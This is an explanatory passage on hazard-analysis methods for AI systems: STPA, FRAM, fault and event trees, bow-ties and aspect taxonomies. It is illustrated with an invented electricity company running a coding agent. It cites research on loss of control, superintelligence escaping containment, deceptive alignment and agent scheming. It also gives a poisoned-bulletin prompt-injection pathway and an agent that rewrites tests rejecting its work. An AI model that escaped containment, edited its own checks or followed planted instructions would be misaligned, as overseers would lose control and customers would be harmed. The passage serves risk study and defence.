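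Leveson and Thomas describe real accidents of this kind. Software on the Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software's requirements did not cover it, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so gently in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

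Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found, as well as some that those methods missed, and at lower cost. Most of the comparisons concerned conventional engineering, and applications to AI are fewer and more recent.

### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how far STPA needed to change for machine learning. They applied it to three systems and used the results to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system, at a Dutch hospital, warned doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. Another, in Canada, set insulin doses for people with diabetes using reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. The third was an image generator of the kind film-makers use for storyboards. None was an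 agent in the current sense, but the paper suggests that mapping who has control, and where control is missing, could help analysts examine agents too.

Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams for each system, nine in all, covering stages such as data collection, model development and use. They included losses that a traditional safety analysis would leave out, such as patients' privacy and artists' creativity. They also found that an AI component can move to a different position in the control structure. The sepsis software gives advice, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the software in effect controls the doctors. The same could happen at the electricity company if managers told reviewers to approve every change that passed its tests.

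The tests for unsafe control actions needed little adaptation. Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a system can do before anyone adjusts the safeguards. A more ordinary cause that recurred in their cases was that the people who built a model often had no way to give feedback to the people who had collected its data.

The sepsis case shows most clearly what the method adds to a test of the model. An audit examines only the model's warnings and might find their accuracy acceptable. But a doctor who misreads an imperfect warning, or trusts it too much, could still make the wrong diagnosis.

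The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the paper acknowledges that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. It recommends having several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. Describing every relationship as control and feedback also leaves out much of how people work together. For example, if the electricity company's reviewer approves a doubtful change to avoid an argument with a colleague, no arrow in the control structure represents that reason.

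### How people lose control of an AI system

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the same theory, STAMP, to organise a scattered debate about loss of control. Some researchers use the term for a sudden escape by a powerful AI system, and others for a slow growth of dependence on AI. Under STAMP, in both cases a system leaves its safety limits because it is inadequately controlled. Barrett and colleagues described a simple loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and listed what could go wrong in each part.

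Controllers may lack rules because AI develops faster than regulation, or managers may relax the rules after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety. Controllers' beliefs about the AI may be out of date, so they overestimate or underestimate what it can do. The AI may pursue a goal other than the intended one. The channels for orders and feedback may be slow or inaccurate.

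Two of these factors, speed and dependence, directly affect the stop order. When an AI acts faster than people can respond to what they see, the people have to act on predictions, and Barrett and colleagues expect predictions about a complex AI to be poor. Dependence can make people unwilling to give an order they know is right. Once nobody at the electricity company can write control software by hand, the duty engineer might hesitate to stop the agent on an evening when an urgent repair is due.

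Barrett and colleagues also describe how controls weaken gradually. An organisation that has had no accidents grows complacent, and its understanding of the system becomes outdated. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Following Leveson, they warn against responding only to that event, and recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes.

They tested their list on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the agent learns to recognise plots by patterns that work better than the agency's key terms. Staff notice that it has not flagged some messages containing those terms and order a correction, which makes the agent more likely to miss a plot. The order is reasonable given what the staff believe, but their process model is incomplete. The case shows that the list can help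 analysts think of scenarios, but because it is invented, it is not evidence of how often they occur.

The list covers one simple loop during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues left out systems that modify their own training and groups of agents, did not compare their framework with others, and do not claim that the list is complete. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to an AI far more capable than its overseers, for which there might be no workable control structure. They say an analysis could still be useful if it led designers to conclude that they should not build the system.

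### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues moved from a general loop to a particular workplace, a company that develops advanced AI and uses its own coding agent internally. They based this generic company on developers' public reports, legislation and research, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted permissions. They decided against FMEA and fault trees, which they considered too dependent on failures of individual parts.

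The analysis covered six things the company could lose: intellectual property, adherence to ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. It excluded society, which it treated as a larger system, so harm to the public appears only indirectly, for instance as damage to the company's reputation or legal position.

From these they derived eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the abilities of the model in use and an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The control structure has three controllers (the safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent itself), with the company's code at the bottom. The controllers can give seven kinds of order in total, and Carlucci and colleagues found 22 ways those orders could be unsafe.

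They single out a late stop, in which the safety team orders the shutdown of a copy of the agent after that copy has already produced harmful output. They highlight two causes. The team may recognise the danger but be delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning may wait in a queue before reaching the team. In a related scenario, automated systems have already picked up the output by the time the order arrives.

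Carlucci and colleagues describe a current delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and human review, a figure they took from OpenAI's description of its monitoring. There is no public information on how much an agent typically does in that half-hour, so the analysis cannot establish whether the delay is too long at any real company. It does show that the delay should be compared with how much the agent does in that time. Where oversight is slower than the agent, they recommend that the company slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up.

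They used a language model to write about 250 loss scenarios and a separate copy to group them into 35 general types. They caution that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the same concern by applying STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An electricity company that used such a tool would need to record which model version produced each entry.

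### How normal work wears down safeguards

In STPA, analysts look for commands that could be unsafe. In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), they study how ordinary variations in linked tasks combine. People and machines rarely do a task in exactly the same way twice, and most of the variation is harmless. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 2012 book by Hollnagel for FRAM.

Analysts using FRAM describe each task by up to six aspects. For the electricity company's review of a change, the input is the change itself, the precondition is a completed test run, the resource is the reviewer's attention, the control is the set of review rules, the time limit is the scheduled installation, and the output is a decision. Two tasks are linked when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. On a given day, the specification might be slightly vague, the tests slightly out of date and the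 reviewer slightly tired. Nobody would call any of these a failure, but together they could let a swapped switch command through, a combined effect known as resonance.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled four everyday tasks: directing the agent, writing code, integrating the code and monitoring the agent. Two background tasks supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. They then considered what would happen if several tasks were at the edge of acceptable performance at once, and described four patterns.

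In correlated control drift, the safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to the permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and keep the same review rules while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. The result resembles a slow common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

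Changing the model can suddenly create a similar gap, a pattern they call model swap discontinuity. When the electricity company's supplier replaces the model in June, the tests and alarms are still designed to catch the old model's mistakes.

Codebase saturation takes months. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and eventually much of that code is its own. The tests and documentation come to reflect its judgement too. If the electricity company's agent consistently misreads an old naming convention and also helps write the tests, the tests that should catch the error will contain it.

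The remaining pattern, rationale-anchored review, can occur when a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code itself. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask whether the intention was right. Carlucci and colleagues stress that careful reviewers do this too, so giving reviewers more time would not solve the problem. The electricity company could show its reviewer the specification and the code, and add the agent's explanation only after the reviewer has formed a view.

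All four patterns are hypotheses, because FRAM calls for direct observation of how people work and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how the work is supposed to go. They discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They also had to depart from the standard method, which treats technology as predictable, because a coding agent's output varies as much as a person's and is produced at machine speed.

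FRAM also assumes that the people and systems involved are all doing their best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent that deliberately works against its overseers, and the method is not suited to analysing such an agent. A company worried about deliberate sabotage would have to study it separately.

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection. A hazard's absence from one team's list is therefore weak evidence of safety.

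They also declined to rank what they found, either in these two analyses or in a separate check of developers' published safety frameworks. Estimating severity and likelihood requires data on how often things happen, and they thought estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who can see its incident records, the volume of its monitoring and the workload of its reviewers. The electricity company has such records for its own agent, and could use the logs to work out how long past stop orders took to work, how many changes each reviewer handled in a day, and how many exceptions to the agent's permissions are still in force.

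## Working backwards from a loss

With records like these, the electricity company can pick one loss and work out which combinations of failures would cause it, and how often. The usual tool is a fault tree. The top event, placed at the top of the tree, is the outcome to prevent. Analysts have to word it narrowly enough that anyone could tell whether it had happened. "Grid failure" is too broad because it would include outages caused by storms and fallen branches. A better choice is "a change written by the agent cuts off customers, and the company cannot promptly restore the earlier version", or "lasting outage" for short.

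Below the top event, the analysts write its immediate causes, then the causes of those causes. They stop at basic events, which they do not break down further. Gates connect the levels. Under an AND gate, everything listed has to happen, while under an OR gate any one item is enough. This is the tree for a single change, with invented probabilities:

- **Lasting outage** (AND)
  - The agent writes a harmful change: 0.001
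  - The change gets past the checks (OR)
    - Both checks miss it (AND)
      - The tests miss it: 0.1
      - The reviewer misses it: 0.2
    - The company exempted the change from both checks: 0.01
  - Reversal fails: 0.05

A harmful change here is one that would cause an outage once installed. The exemptions are for urgent repairs, about one change in a hundred.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a standard way to find the minimal cut sets. The analyst starts from the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs, keeping the inputs of an AND gate together in one row and putting the inputs of an OR gate in separate rows. The analyst then deletes any row that contains all the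 events in a shorter row.

For the lasting outage, the opening row is "harmful change, gets past the checks, reversal fails". The middle item is an OR gate, so the row splits in two, and replacing the remaining AND gate gives the final list:

1. Harmful change, tests miss it, reviewer misses it, reversal fails.
2. Harmful change, exemption, reversal fails.

The list is useful even before anyone adds numbers to it. Better tests would help only with the first set, but a more reliable reversal procedure would help with both. The second set is also shorter, because an exemption removes two safeguards at once. If any set contained only one event, that event could cause the outage by itself.

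### Multiplying and adding

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. If the events are independent, so that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, the analyst can simply multiply their separate probabilities. Assume for now that all the events in the tree are independent. For each change, the two cut sets then have these probabilities:

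- Both checks miss it: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.
- Exemption: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or 0.5 in a million.

Under an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the chance that both events happen, which the sum has counted twice. When the probabilities are small, the overlap is tiny and the plain sum is close enough. Here the sum gives 1.5 in a million, and the exact answer is 1.49 in a million. Jahanian shows that for ordinary fault trees the plain sum can overstate the risk but never understate it. The sum is inaccurate when probabilities are large. For two independent events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, it gives 1.3, which is impossible, and the correct figure is 0.88.

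If each change has a 1.5 in a million chance of causing a lasting outage, 10,000 changes a year would cause 0.015 lasting outages a year. That is about a 1.5% chance of one in any year, or one every 67 years on average.

### When the checks fail together

The 1.5% figure holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the gaps in the tests. Suppose staff base the tests for each change on the agent's explanation of it, and the reviewer reads the same explanation. If the agent has misread a specification, its explanation repeats the misreading. The code passes the tests because it does what the explanation describes, and the reviewer may approve it for the same reason.

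If the reviewer instead misses 80% of the harmful changes that the tests missed, the probability of the first cut set becomes 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 in a million. Adding the exemption route brings the total to 4.5 in a million for each change, or about 4.5% a year, which is three times the earlier figure.

Neither check need be any worse by itself. Imagine that the company plants 1,000 known faults and puts every one through both checks:

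| | Independent checks | Checks that share the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer misses | 200 | 200 |
| Both miss | 20 | 80 |

If the company measured each check separately, it would get miss rates of 10% and 20% in both cases and would have no reason to suspect a problem. To find it, the company has to measure how often the reviewer catches the faults that the tests missed.

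The weakness is a common-cause failure, and an analyst can add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) formally defines fault trees so that one basic event can sit under several gates, which means a fault tree need not be a tree in the strict mathematical sense. The company's analysts would put "misleading explanation" under both "tests miss it" and "reviewer misses it". This creates a third minimal cut set: a harmful change, a misleading explanation and a failed reversal. It has three events, although the route through both checks seemed to need four.

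If a misleading explanation always defeats both checks, and all other misses are independent, then this shared cause accounts for about 77 of the 80 planted faults that got past both checks. Only about three got through by coincidence. A second reviewer who read the same explanation would therefore cut the yearly figure only from 4.5% to about 4.4%. If the checks were independent, the yearly figure would be 1.5%, and a second reviewer would cut it to 0.7%.

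Dependence could raise the figure only so far because, as Jahanian notes, a cut set can never be more probable than its least probable event. For the route through both checks, that event is the harmful change, at 0.001, which puts the upper limit at ten lasting outages a year. Nobody would expect every safeguard to fail every time, but the safeguards account for a factor of 1,000 in the calculation, and multiplying their separate failure rates is justified only if they fail independently.

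Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. On a larger scale, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures of essential institutions may be correlated if the institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure. For example, a second electricity company would not be an independent source of emergency power if it bought the same agent and used the same kind of explanation in its reviews.

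### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction and branches at each safeguard. In a reactor study, the starting event might be a loss of coolant, and Jackson and colleagues give core damage and safe shutdown as possible endings.

In the electricity example, the starting event is that the agent writes a harmful change. At a rate of 0.001 over 10,000 changes a year, this happens ten times a year. The branches follow the order in which the safeguards act: whether the change is exempt, then the tests, the reviewer and the reversal procedure. Multiplying the starting frequency by the probabilities along each path gives the yearly frequency of each ending.

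| Ending | Independent checks | Checks that share the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests stop the change | 8.91 | 8.91 |
| Reviewer stops the change | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Change causes an outage, and reversal works | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Change causes an outage, and reversal fails | 0.015 | 0.045 |

The bottom row agrees with the fault tree. The row above it contains brief outages, which the fault tree left out because they were not its top event. A brief outage would happen about once every three and a half years with independent checks, and about once every 14 months with the shared explanation. Even with the shared explanation, the company would wait 22 years on average for a lasting outage, which is too long to wait to learn about the shared cause, but a few years of records of brief outages could give it an early warning.

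Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI misuse that begins when a developer releases a model capable of very convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) without adequate safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

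Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to set out the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard to calculate the probability that it fails. They need to take care when two of those fault trees contain the same basic event. In the electricity example, "misleading explanation" would appear in the fault trees for both the tests and the reviewer, and multiplying the two results along a path would repeat the mistake that produced the 1.5%.

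### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Barriers that might prevent the event go on the left, and barriers that might limit the damage go on the right. The electricity company could put "a harmful change is running on live switches" in the middle, the tests and the reviewer on the left, and the reversal procedure, crews who can work switches by hand, and the hospital's backup generator on the right.

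Touzet and colleagues give a bow-tie for a much larger event, in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include deceptive alignment and rapid self-improvement, and the preventive barriers include limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. On the right, the agent acquires resources and pursues its own goals, and the barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram makes it easy to see that most of the barriers on the right would need preparation long before the event and would depend on people outside the company that built the agent.

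Koessler and Schuett gave bow-ties the middle of their three grades of recommendation. They liked the focus on controls, including ongoing practices such as training and inspection, but considered the method's simplicity a major limitation. A bow-tie usually shows barriers side by side, which can make two barriers that rely on the same explanation look independent.

A fault tree is the better choice when analysts have one outcome to prevent and suspect that several combinations of events could cause it. An event tree is better when they know how the trouble starts but not how it might end, or when the order of the safeguards matters. A bow-tie works well in a meeting where managers need to agree on who maintains each barrier, but the company would return to the underlying trees for calculations.

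### Published trees for AI catastrophe

The best-known fault tree for an AI catastrophe comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Two things have to happen together: the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it then acts unsafely. Each of these needs three conditions, so the tree's third level has six, all under AND gates:

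- Superintelligence is possible through AI that repeatedly improves itself or builds better successors.
- People create a "seed" AI that can begin this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any one condition is missing, this kind of catastrophe does not happen. The conditions branch into more specific causes. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or could copy a whole human brain. A brain copy needs all three steps under an AND gate (scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital form, and running the simulation), while the new designs are alternatives under an OR gate. Barrett and Baum distinguish three ways humans could try to make the AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail, and whether the failure happens before or during the AI's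 self-improvement, which gives 30 items at the bottom of one branch.

They took the structure from published arguments and assigned no probabilities. Where they did not know which gate to use, they drew an "AND/OR?" gate. For example, one version of the branch on safe goals lists four measures that designers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same as it improves itself. If any one measure is enough for safety, the branch fails only when all four fail, and the gate is AND. If safety needs all four, one failure is enough, and the gate is OR. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the branch would fail about 6% of the time with an AND gate and about 94% with an OR gate. More accurate estimates for the four measures would therefore be of limited use until somebody settled the gate.

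The wording of a tree can create the same doubt unintentionally. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent and escaping containment, which would need an AND gate instead of an OR gate. Anyone estimating the branch's probability would have to decide which gate Barrett and Baum meant.

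Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned probabilities to the six main conditions. They used a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, estimated the probabilities that each man's arguments implied, and gave more weight to whichever man they found more convincing. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied the probabilities himself.

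| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People create a seed AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Nothing deters the AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Catastrophe (product)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | **0.25** |

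The 25% illustrates the method and is a poor basis for a forecast. Baum and colleagues set three of the six inputs to 1 for convenience, though they thought the true probability of anyone creating a seed AI was much lower. They estimated the rest with little effort and warned that many could be wrong, even by several orders of magnitude. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. They gave Goertzel's view on containment a weight of 0.9, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. However, giving Bostrom's view on containment full weight would raise the total only to 30%, because they had put the two estimates just 0.1 apart.

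Dependence between the conditions is a harder problem for the calculation. Baum and colleagues observe that strict confinement might make containment more likely to succeed but give the AI less opportunity to learn human values, so the same decision could lower one probability and raise another. Each expert's estimates may also be right or wrong together. If one of the two experts is right about every condition, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31. Weighting the two equally on each condition separately gives 0.26.

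Timing is another difficulty. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum (2017) describe the danger as a race in which safety measures have to arrive before superintelligence does. Their fault tree doesn't represent timing, so they suggest adding event trees for when each technology might appear. One has a branch for a breakthrough in each year from 2015 to 2100, and each branch needs a probability.

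Newer work has not supplied the missing numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki map routes to human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence, but give no probabilities. They treat each step as a separate claim, so evidence of an AI escaping oversight would not show that people would then be unable to recover. They also warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal formula. Such a formula would give a risk of zero for an AI with no direct access to outside tools, even though people can still act on its advice. A fault tree can avoid this problem by giving each route its own AND gate and joining the routes under an OR gate. Sienicki and Sienicki separate four routes in this way: AI that pursues the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competitive pressure. The routes can still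 share causes, since competition may also weaken the safeguards on the other three.

A tree can also divide up a limit instead of calculating a total. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company it calls RobotCorp. Harm that involves no human malice must have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The argument allots 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and to scheming by an AI agent. It then splits scheming into harm through product code that the agent writes and harm through its direct actions on the company's systems. The shares for those two routes are not yet set, but the claim about product code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct actions unless that figure is lowered. These numbers are targets, and the company would still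 need evidence that it met them. If the electricity company adopted 1 in 20,000 as its yearly limit for lasting outages, its 1.5% would be 300 times that limit.

### Conditions, decisions and gradual change

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-ties, partly because these methods focus on broken parts and partly because they need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Koessler and Schuett thought the trees were too simple because trees reduce complex causes to binary events and linear chains.

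Barrett and Baum use fault trees more broadly than these objections suggest. Their tree includes conditions as well as events, and they add decisions, such as whether to set up boards that review risky research. They argue that superintelligence is new in some respects, but that a catastrophe would still involve people, technology and a sequence of events, as other technological disasters do. In the electricity company's tree, the exemption is a decision. If managers abolished it, the yearly figure would fall from 1.5% to 1%, but urgent repairs would have to wait for the checks.

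The reliability engineers' arithmetic also allows for conditions that last. Jahanian advises treating an event as an interval of time, because two independent events would almost never begin at exactly the same moment. Suppose, for example, that the company's backup develops a hidden fault about once every ten years, and an annual drill reveals it. The fault lasts half a year on average, so the backup is out of order about 5% of the time, which would account for the 0.05 in the tree. With a monthly drill, the figure would be about 0.4%. The broken backup belongs in the tree, even though it doesn't trigger anything, because it determines whether a brief outage becomes a lasting one.

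Fault trees can also represent interactions between working parts. For example, two changes, the 30-second wait and the repeated order, together kept a switch from closing. An analyst can put both under an AND gate, although neither is a failure. As with an FMEA, somebody has to think of the combination first. The objection about interactions therefore applies more strongly to using fault trees to discover hazards than to using them for calculations about hazards that another method has found.

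Safeguards that cause harm by working are harder to model. Jahanian gives the example of a gas pipe with a valve that closes when the pipe leaks. If the valve fails, gas escapes and may ignite. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe may burst unless a relief valve opens. When the leak, the ignition and the failure of each valve each have a 5% probability, the route in which the closing valve works accounts for 95% of the explosions. The tree needs a NOT gate to show this route, which the original method did not include, and the sum of the cut sets' probabilities is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit. The electricity company's stop order poses a similar problem, because it can leave neighbouring substations running incompatible software when it works.

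A firmer limit of fault trees is that they cannot show a feedback loop that causes gradual change. Over two years, the reviewer's miss rate might drift from 20% to 60%, and exemptions might grow from 1% of changes to 5%. Even if the checks remained independent, the yearly figure would rise from 1.5% to 5.5% without any identifiable starting event. The company could follow the rise by recalculating the tree every few months. But the tree could not show the cause if a quiet year led to more exemptions, the exempted changes happened to cause no trouble, and the next quiet year led to still more exemptions. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* defines a fault tree so that no event can be among its own causes, which rules out such loops.

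## Enumerating scenarios systematically

A fault tree covers one outcome and an event tree covers one starting event, so analysts must choose which trees to draw. If the electricity company draws them only for accidents its staff already worry about, it may study the wrong ones in detail. It cannot draw a tree for everything either. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and recommend sampling the possibilities according to a plan. Analysts can base the plan on a general taxonomy of AI systems, a table of combinations, or a set of typical attackers and targets.

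### A taxonomy of system aspects

In the PRA for AI framework, an aspect is a characteristic of an AI system or of the world it affects. Aspects fall into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reason, plan or use software tools.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in cybersecurity or biology.
- Affordances are the access, resources and settings that let the system act.
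- Impact domains are the places where harm finally occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists 61 aspects in ten groups. Two further levels list clusters of hazards and individual hazards, but only as examples, and assessors have to add the hazards of their own system. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest drawing on hazard lists from older fields, catalogues of AI hazards in a single industry, AI incident databases, and ideas from experts and language models. For example, an assessor who finds phishing in a standard catalogue of hacking techniques might add phishing messages that an AI tailors to each victim.

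Assessors then search the taxonomy in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and look for the level at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. Suppose the electricity company's reviewer can read at most 40 changes a day. The agent now writes about 27, but nothing in its design prevents it from writing 400. When only its speed increases, the critical level is 40 changes a day, above which the company must either let changes pile up or install some unread.

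Assessors can treat an impact domain in the same way, by keeping the agent fixed and imagining that the people it affects become more vulnerable. If most homes in the region switched from gas to electric heating, a two-hour outage that used to be a nuisance could become dangerous on a freezing night.

Holding everything else fixed is artificial, because a new model is usually better at many things at once. But it lets assessors tell which change created the hazard, and therefore what to limit.

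### Harm from success

The next step is to search for hazards from both incompetence and competence. A hazard comes from incompetence when the system tries to do something useful and fails, and from competence when it succeeds at something nobody wanted. Almost any aspect can produce both kinds of hazard.

| Aspect of the agent | Harm from incompetence | Harm from competence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of software tools | Runs the installer on the wrong folder | Discovers that it can edit the tests |
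| Dealing with people | Writes explanations too confusing for the reviewer to check | Writes explanations so convincing that the reviewer stops reading the code |
| Speed and scale | Finishes an urgent repair after the storm has arrived | Writes more changes than anyone can read |

Most of the rows in the company's FMEA worksheet describe incompetence, which is natural for a method built around failure. Common measures such as accuracy are also biased toward incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that harm from competence is harder to predict, because a system can reach its goal in many ways that no specification covers, and they expect it to cause the larger losses. They concede that one could call every such case a failure of specification, but they keep the distinction between competence and incompetence because it directs attention to different scenarios.

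A hazard can also come from a strength and a weakness together. An agent might be very good at getting an urgent repair installed quickly but very bad at recognising that a crew is still working on the line. A team that tested only the agent's speed would miss this danger.

### Pairs of aspects

The remaining search is for harms that need two aspects together. One aspect may enable a harm that the other could not cause alone, make an existing risk worse, or change the nature of that risk. For example, write access to the test folder and persistence can each be harmless alone, but an agent with both may keep trying until it rewrites a test that rejects its work.

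The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of aspects. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, which would take a team 305 hours to consider at ten minutes each. The ten groups form only 45 pairs, which would take seven and a half hours, but this shortcut misses pairs within a group, such as autonomy and awareness of being in a test. Jackson and colleagues describe the same growth in the number of correlations between a risk model's parameters. They report that most current models are built on the assumption that the parameters are independent, which avoids the problem but is rarely justified.

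The 61 aspects form 35,990 sets of three, which is too many to search exhaustively, but some of these sets are important. Skilled reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could together allow an AI to plan an attack that would be impossible with only two of them. For these larger sets, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known threats and threats that experts can imagine.

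Wisakanto and colleagues' evidence for the taxonomy is still mainly expert opinion. Reviewers from other high-risk fields liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and its attention to harm from competence, but wanted assessors to do calibration exercises before they begin. The team leaves measuring the taxonomy's coverage to future studies.

### Tracing a pathway in both directions

Searching the taxonomy produces hazards, but assessors still have to connect each one to a harm. In PRA for AI, a complete pathway has six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an attacker who adds a poisoned document to the library that an AI system searches to answer questions. The electricity company could face a similar attack.

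| Element | Published example | Electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its library | The agent files manufacturers' bulletins for later use |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker can submit a document with hidden instructions | An attacker can send a forged bulletin about one type of switch |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it | The agent files the bulletin as genuine |
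| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | The system recalls the document during a routine query and follows the instructions | The agent consults the bulletin for every change to that type of switch |
| Hazard next to the harm | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider | Switches open when operators order them to close |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security | Society's infrastructure: homes lose power |

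Assessors can trace a pathway forward from its source, often with an event tree, or backward from the harm, often with a fault tree. Tracing forward from the agent's document library leads them to the forged bulletin. Tracing backward, they start with the homes that lost power and look for what could have given the agent a false belief about the switches. Possible causes include the forged bulletin, a specification with an old naming convention, and outdated manuals in the training data. If the forward search missed the last two, it has a gap.

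The framework also includes 26 propagation operators, which assessors can apply to an existing pathway to create variants. "Correlation", for example, covers harm that emerges when many copies of a system make the same decision. In a correlated variant of the forged bulletin scenario, the attacker might send the bulletin to ten electricity companies that use the same agent, so that none of them could lend emergency power to the others. In an "accumulation" variant, the bulletin might slightly shorten the life of each switch, with no visible effect for years.

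### Combining values and deleting contradictions

Morphological analysis generates scenarios from a table instead of a general taxonomy. The analysts choose a few dimensions, list the possible values of each, form every combination, and delete the combinations that contradict themselves. The electricity company might use four dimensions with four values each:

| Origin of the fault | Way past the checks | Extent | Obstacle to recovery |
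|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a specification | Tests and reviewer both miss it | One substation | Nobody notices |
| Agent finds a trick that passes the tests | Change is exempt as an urgent repair | One region | Stop order comes late |
| Outsider plants a false document | Somebody has altered the tests | Every substation | Backup lacks the settings |
| Installer picks the wrong file | Fault arises after approval | Control-room display only | Fault is one of 300 recent changes |

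Each scenario combines one value from each column, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 scenarios. The analysts compare values two at a time and delete every scenario containing two values that cannot occur together, so they do not need to read all 256. The four columns form six pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 96 comparisons.

| Reason for deletion | Pairs of values deleted | Scenarios left |
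|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 256 |
| An installer error arises after approval, and the other three origins come before it | 6 | 160 |
| An exempt change faces no tests to trick | 1 | 144 |
| A late stop order makes no difference to a fault that cannot spread beyond one substation or the display | 2 | 126 |

Nine deletions removed more than half of the scenarios. This approach saves much more work in larger tables. Ten dimensions with four values each would give 1,048,576 scenarios but only 720 pairs of values to compare.

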